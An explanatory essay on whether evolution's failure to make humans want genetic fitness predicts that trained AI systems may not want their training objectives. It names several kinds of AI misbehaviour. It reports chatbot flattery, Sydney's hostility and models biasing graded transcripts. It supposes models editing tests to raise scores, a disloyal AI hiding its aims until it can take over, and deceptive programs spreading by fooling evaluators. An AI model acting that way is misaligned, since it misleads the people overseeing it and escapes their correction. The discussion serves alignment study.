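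*The Evolution Argument Sucks* defends human desires by arguing that if people had cared more about babies and less about everything else, they might never have built an industrial civilisation, and there might be fewer people today. A commenter replied that nobody could measure this, whereas the number of babies people have now is easy to measure, and is much better than chance but much worse than the best possible. The post's author answered that selection could have made people more obsessed with babies and did not, so a stronger obsession must have had drawbacks. That is reasonable for drawbacks that affected our ancestors, such as neglected neighbours or poorer hunting. But the population boom of the last two centuries cannot explain why our ancestors' desires evolved, because it happened afterwards.

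### What future births could settle

| View | What it counts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are a success, as Cannell holds | People alive, compared with other apes | A fall in human numbers towards those of other apes |
| Old preferences still operate, as Sotala holds | The desires people act on | A disappearing wish for children, even where children are cheap to raise |
| Proxies have come apart from reproduction | Births, compared with the number that would leave most descendants | Small families overtaking large ones in later generations |

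Census figures from this century can't refute Cannell's view or do much to confirm it. Even if women everywhere had an average of 1.5 children, each generation would be about three quarters the size of the last, and the population would take 32 generations, or nearly a thousand years, to fall 10,000-fold.

We could learn sooner from birth registers whether low fertility will last. One commenter on Cannell's post expects groups with large families, such as the Amish, to eventually outnumber everyone else. Another replies that the differences in family size are mostly cultural, and that no community is immune to outside influence. Suppose 1 per cent of a population has three children per couple and everyone else has 1.5. If the children always follow their parents' example, the population shrinks to 29 per cent of its original size after six generations and then starts to grow. After seven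 generations, the large-family group makes up more than half of it. But if half of that group's children adopt the majority's habits in each generation, the group never exceeds 1 per cent of the population, and the population keeps shrinking.

Whether large families raise children who also want large families therefore matters more than how many children those families have. In the Swedish data, people who grew up with six or more siblings had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families with one or two children, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But twentieth-century Sweden had few closed communities like the Amish, so registers that follow such communities and the people who leave them would be a better guide.

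## What the human case shows about the goals of trained AI systems

Human birth rates come up in arguments about AI because Yudkowsky and Soares treat human beings as the one known case of an optimising process that produced general intelligence. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection optimised human beings for inclusive genetic fitness and nothing else.
2. Human beings do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness, even now that they understand it.
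3. So a process can optimise a mind very hard for an objective without making the mind want that objective.
4. Engineers make AI systems by optimising them for a training objective.
5. A trained AI may therefore not pursue its training objective.

Alignment researchers call this outcome inner misalignment, which means that a trained system's own goals differ from the objective used to train it. The human case supports only the weak conclusion that this can happen. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that conclusion, since one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee that the goals and the objective will match.

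Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a much stronger conclusion. *IABIED Book Review*, a summary of the debate over their 2025 book, quotes its thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The human case can't establish this without further premises about how likely a mismatch is, whether engineers would notice and correct it, and what a powerful AI with the wrong goals would do. A defender of the book replies that it does supply further premises, including that some mismatches would be hard to spot or repair and that others would appear only after an AI had reflected at length or built new AIs.

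In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares hopes everyone will agree that people trade genetic fitness off against other things. He expects more resistance to his claim that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. His reason for the second claim is that two goals that agree in ordinary conditions often diverge when a powerful agent pushes one of them to an extreme.

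Turner objects in a comment that this proves too much. He imagines a copy of himself that differs only in valuing coffee at about $40 a month, and doubts that the two would seriously conflict if one of them became very powerful. He is right that a mismatch need not grow, but coffee is an easy case because a small amount satisfies the copy. An AI that always wanted more of something, and needed land or energy to make it, would be harder for people to live alongside.

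### If evolution never had a definite objective

The first premise is false as stated if nothing specifies what to count or when to count it. The weak conclusion still holds, because it requires only the vaguer premise that selection favoured alleles whose carriers left more descendants in past environments. Most people who understand this don't make leaving more descendants their aim, however one counts them.

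The strong conclusion is weakened more, because it depends on how far human goals have strayed, and that depends on what one counts. Humans are a great success by Cannell's count of gene copies, but not by allele shares or surviving children. An engineer therefore can't use the human case to work out how far an AI might stray.

Soares replies that vagueness doesn't help. He thinks people wouldn't have cared even if evolution could have told them that it really wanted them to stick to their genes. Human wishes are vague too, and he expects an AI to treat them the same way. It might find an interpretation of those wishes under which people would object to its plans, conclude that people are too incoherent to have clear goals, and carry on. He jokes that such an AI would use "goodness-condoms" to get what it enjoyed without producing anything people value.

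Soares's point about vague wishes is a good reply to anyone who finds vagueness reassuring, but it concerns a different kind of failure from the one at issue. The training procedure computes an exact number even when the engineer's wishes are vague. An AI could go wrong because that number fails to capture the wishes, or because the AI doesn't come to want what the number measures. Soares's point is about the first kind of failure. The argument from evolution was supposed to be evidence of the second, and a case with no exact number is poor evidence about whether an AI will come to want what such a number measures.

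### Training on a constant criterion

Sotala draws an optimistic lesson from the human case. He used the example of moths to argue that selection has no single target, whereas engineers who train an AI to classify pictures apply the same criterion throughout. He therefore expects the AI to match its criterion better than people match genetic fitness. He thinks that training an AI to care about human values would resemble selecting people to care about their children, which most people still do, and that an AI trained only on human values wouldn't have people's competing desires. He adds that we should be careful when arguing from analogy, and that more direct arguments about AI do seem worrying.

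One commenter on his post replies that selection always equally favours all tendencies that produce the same results in training. Suppose human raters reward an AI for correct answers but can't detect some of its errors. The AI can then earn the same reward by being right or by seeming right, even if the raters' criterion never changes. On this view, people ended up with simpler desires than a desire for genetic fitness because the simpler ones worked as well in ancestral conditions, and an AI will likewise acquire whatever is simplest to learn.

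Animal breeders have met this problem with criteria that never changed. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, mentions attempts to select insects for small populations. The insects evolved to eat larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer. Both criteria were definite and measurable, but the animals met them in ways the breeders hadn't wanted. A constant criterion therefore makes training more likely to produce whatever scores well, which helps only if nothing undesirable also scores well.

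The commenter who called "IGF is the objective" sloppy shorthand thinks the argument needs only abstract motives rather than a single objective. Motives such as curiosity or the fear of death leave people to work out what to do. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people with the same ancient motives learned to make vaccines, set up international bodies and eradicated smallpox. An AI with abstract motives might likewise behave in familiar ways until it gained new options.

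Sotala answers that people in the distant past would have understood the motive if someone had told them about sorcerers who destroyed a disease for ever. He accepts that an AI's behaviour may change by some unknown amount as it becomes more capable, but denies that human history shows the change will be catastrophic. This seems right, but it is limited comfort to an engineer, who also has to worry about what an AI does. Recognisable motives can still lead to dangerous actions, as they did when people built the first nuclear weapons.

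### Counting the human case as a success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell compares human genes to humanity and human brains to AI. In this analogy, misalignment would have meant that intelligence drove humans to extinction, a score of zero, but humans are numerous. He thinks evolution adapted the brain's safeguards along with its new abilities. He also rejects any appeal to a future in which AI wipes people out, because that assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

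He is right about the circularity. But TekhneMakre complains that if anyone can take the most extreme result of a search and say the search was for that result all along, no search ever goes wrong. The evidence is also weaker than it looks because, as Cannell acknowledges, people wouldn't be here to discuss the question if the human brain had led to our extinction.

Even if humans are a success, they succeed as a species of many individuals whose odd desires partly cancel out. Cannell hopes for something similar with AI. If power is spread over many systems that are each slightly aligned with humanity but otherwise want different things, their shared concern for humanity should dominate. This requires their other desires to differ, but systems trained on the same text by the same methods might share them.

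Cannell agrees that the comparison doesn't hold if one AI suddenly takes over. He likens that case to a single medieval person taking over the world by magic, and gives a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well as measured by genetic fitness. He calls the remaining 10 to 50 per cent chance of a bad outcome high.

### How training differs from natural selection

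Developers usually make a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

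| | Natural selection | Reinforcement learning | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the objective written down? | No | Yes, as a rule for giving rewards or a program that imitates human ratings | Yes, as the error in predicting text |
| Does anything measure it? | No, carriers of an allele just leave more or fewer offspring | Yes, often once per attempt | Yes, at every word |
| Is it fixed? | Alleles always compete to leave more copies than their rivals, but what succeeds depends on rivals and surroundings | Usually during one run, though developers can revise it | Yes |
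| What does it change? | Genomes, which then build brains | The system's own weights | The system's own weights |

Pope regards the last row as crucial. Natural selection adjusts the genes that set up a brain's rewards and its way of learning. Each person then learns for a lifetime from whatever happens to them. Meanwhile, selection can't correct a misplaced reward or supply a better example. It can only slightly change the next generation's genes. AI developers change the mind itself, and if it goes wrong they can add data or change the rewards.

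According to Pope, a developer who wanted to repeat the human case would have to build a learner inside the AI with an objective that made no mention of human values, give that learner billions of times as much optimising power as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares a genome to the architecture and settings that developers choose before training starts. Choosing those alone would be a hopeless way to give an AI the right values, but no developer is trying to do that.

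Turner argued that genes can't locate a learned concept in the brain. If that is right, this limit alone could explain why people don't want to spread their genes. Gradient descent doesn't have to work through a genome, which greatly weakens the analogy between evolution and AI training.

Some people keep the analogy but change what evolution stands for. One commenter compares it to the whole field of AI research, and compares a person's lifetime of learning to a training run. Lifetime learning also produces a mismatch, because people don't simply value whatever would maximise their brain's rewards. For instance, someone might refuse a drug because it would be so pleasant that he would want nothing else. This mismatch is better evidence that a trained system may not want its own reward, because the genome can't explain it. It is also less alarming, since what people value is usually related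 to what has rewarded them.

Newer language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and some readers have asked whether this recreates Pope's conditions, with each chain being a short lifetime of unsupervised thought. The usual answer is that training can respond to what a chain contains, whereas natural selection had no access to anyone's thoughts. A model also begins each chain with what it learned in training, including a good deal about human values. The first part of this answer would fail if developers let models reason in a form that people can't read.

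### Dense supervision and narrow targets

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* relies mainly on how much feedback training provides. Natural selection affects how many copies of an allele survive but doesn't indicate why, so a great many kinds of mind could have survived it. Training on billions of examples rules out far more of them. She guesses that the simplest system that predicts text well just predicts text, with no hidden plan to make text easier to predict.

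She is less worried than the pessimist about the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from what the pretrained version would have been likely to write, so it can't adopt just any strategy that earns approval. She admits that reinforcement learning would be more dangerous if a system's main abilities came from it. Her argument is therefore weaker the more developers rely on reinforcement learning for a system's abilities.

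The pessimist answers that the results look good because the developers selected them for looking good. He supposes that a future in which people survive requires 100 correct yes-or-no choices about an AI's goals, which random guessing would get right about once in 10^30 attempts. Training a model to behave more like a human might settle a few of those choices. The optimist doubts that the target is so narrow, and asks how much it would matter if someone reconstructed a lost Shakespeare play only approximately. Neither has a way to measure how narrow the target is, and the human case doesn't provide one.

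### Recent criticism

In his review of the book, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that the most basic difference is that developers are trying to produce AIs that behave well in unfamiliar environments, while evolution had no aim of producing beings that would maximise genetic fitness in them. Developers can test a system in many situations, including some designed to provoke bad behaviour, and partly inspect its internal workings. They can also train it not to seek power or copy itself, whereas natural selection strongly favours a tendency to replicate.

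A defender of the book objects that MacAskill's list covers all of AI development, while the analogy concerns a single training run. The objection would be stronger if the book kept the two separate, but other readers thought it didn't. Another commenter raises a more serious problem. Human desires diverged from reproduction when people gained a much wider range of options, and an AI would face a similar change if it became able to take over. Developers can't fully test how it would behave then. They could increase its power gradually, but a disloyal AI, like a disloyal general given one battalion at a time, may wait until it has enough power. Or they could try to trick it into thinking it could take over, which may be very hard.

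The differences MacAskill points to make a mismatch less likely, but nobody has shown by how much. He doesn't need them to remove the danger altogether. In an exchange on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that the book doesn't argue for a "10% chance of ruin" and that he wasn't arguing against one. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether near-certainty of ruin is justified.

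AIs also learn from different material. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the book, Collier points out that the most capable systems learn from human text, which contains human values and ways of thinking. When these systems had acted against people's interests, their motives hadn't been very alien. Chatbots flattered their users, which keeps people coming back. Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, became jealous after it failed to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier adds that developers had since made such open hostility very rare, but agrees that their techniques may not work on more capable and independent systems.

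Collier also observes that in 2006, when Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AIs by hand, he had concluded that an AI's values would be alien. He therefore had some other reason for the conclusion before he had any reason to compare evolution with modern training. This suggests that his confidence never rested mainly on the comparison, though it doesn't refute the comparison.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, from January 2026, goes further and recommends dropping the analogy. In 2005, a broad comparison with evolution might have been part of a reasonable guess about AI. Researchers can now observe how trained systems behave in new situations, and even poor evidence of that kind is better than an analogy. The post compares this to estimating the casualties of a particular war, where the average over all past wars helps little once you know who is fighting.

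### What trained systems have learned

*The Standard Analogy* cites a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Researchers looked inside the network and confirmed that it had learned a genuine method of modular addition. Training for something can therefore produce exactly that thing. But a network that adds numbers has no goals, so it can't show what would happen to a system that has them.

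Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes an Anthropic test that bears more directly on goals. The company asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative judgement would lead to punishment for the author. The models gave positive judgements about 74 per cent of the time. When the company told models with no memory of the earlier exercise that positive judgements would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3 per cent.

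A grader whose only goal was accuracy should have given about the same judgements both times. Something else evidently mattered to these models, most likely a reluctance to have people punished. But this doesn't show inner misalignment, because training may well have rewarded kindness. It also doesn't show whether the models wanted high scores for themselves.

To test whether a model is trying to raise its score, an experimenter would have to separate the score from the task. She could ask the model to fix a faulty program, let it edit the tests that determine its score, and compare what it does when it believes the score will be recorded with what it does when it believes it won't. If the model edited the tests in both cases, it might only be repeating a habit that was rewarded in training, just as someone can like sugar without wanting descendants. Editing them only when it believed the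 score would be recorded would be better evidence that it represented the score and was trying to raise it.

### AI systems that design their successors

The objective in ordinary training does not include making copies of the AI system. Copying would matter more if AI systems designed other AI systems and the successful ones had more successors. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) treats natural selection as a matter of degree and computer viruses as a marginal case of it, because the most infectious viruses spread, but many never mutate and people designed them.

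Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a population of programs in which each program designs its successors. The size of the next generation's population of program *n* is

*y*ₙ(next) = the sum over all programs *m* of *Q*ₙₘ × *f*ₘ × *y*ₘ(now)

- *y*ₘ is the amount of program *m* now in the population.
- *f*ₘ is the fitness of program *m*, meaning the computing resources that people allocate to its descendants.
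- *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* designs program *n* when it designs a successor.

People control *f*, while *Q* depends only on how the programs work. A successor can be completely unlike its parent, and no design recurs, so the possible designs form an endlessly branching tree. A program's fitness doesn't depend on which other programs are running. This excludes cases like allele A, which did worse as it became more common.

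As with the farmer's two plans, a line that leads at first can fall behind. Suppose program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while Y and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. X's line grows to 3 and stays there, while Y's grows to 2, then 4, then 8. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a line its lineage exponent, which is 1 for X and 2 for Y.

Under the assumptions so far, fitness could fall in every generation, because each program might design a slightly worse one. To exclude this, Harris adds a condition called *η*-locking, which requires each program to have at least some fixed probability, *η*, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and designs only further copies. The population therefore always keeps some of the best designs found so far. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit,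 average fitness approaches the highest value that any line of designs can reach, and nearly all programs end up close to it.

Without an upper limit, useless programs can keep reappearing in large numbers, because a new program might be so successful that its successors outnumber all earlier programs, and most of those successors might not work. Even high average fitness may not protect people if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

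Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who judge the programs. Programs inherit the two parts independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Under locking and limited fitness, the population approaches the maximum of both. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 1, total fitness can approach 11 only if both parts approach their maximums. If 1 per cent of a population of locked programs are deceptive and have a fitness of 11, and the rest have a fitness of 10, the deceptive programs are in the majority after 49 generations.

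In this model, deception spreads because people give more resources to programs that deceive. No program needs to want to spread or to deceive anyone, and Harris avoids ascribing intentions to the programs.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that deception and capability are independent. If each unit of deception reduced capability by two units, the best honest program would have a fitness of 10 and the most deceptive would have 9, so selection would favour honesty. If each unit reduced capability by only half a unit, the most deceptive program would have a fitness of 10.5, with 9.5 from capability and 1 from deception, and selection would make the programs less useful as well as more deceptive. Applying the result would require an estimate of how much deception reduces capability, which the model doesn't provide.

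Harris proposes taking human judgement out of reproduction. People would allocate resources to programs according to their automatically scored performance on a well-defined computational task, and would keep fitness within limits. A program would then gain no extra successors by deceiving a person. Harris acknowledges that programs might still exploit faults in the test. An automatic test would also leave out qualities that only people can judge. If honesty had no effect on the score, selection would neither favour deceiving evaluators nor preserve honesty.

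The model also leaves out communication between AIs, alliances, the merging of designs, and any response by programs to what people or other programs do. For example, a program that could predict how people would choose the next test might gain by influencing that choice, which a fixed fitness function can't represent. Harris calls the conclusions provisional for these reasons.
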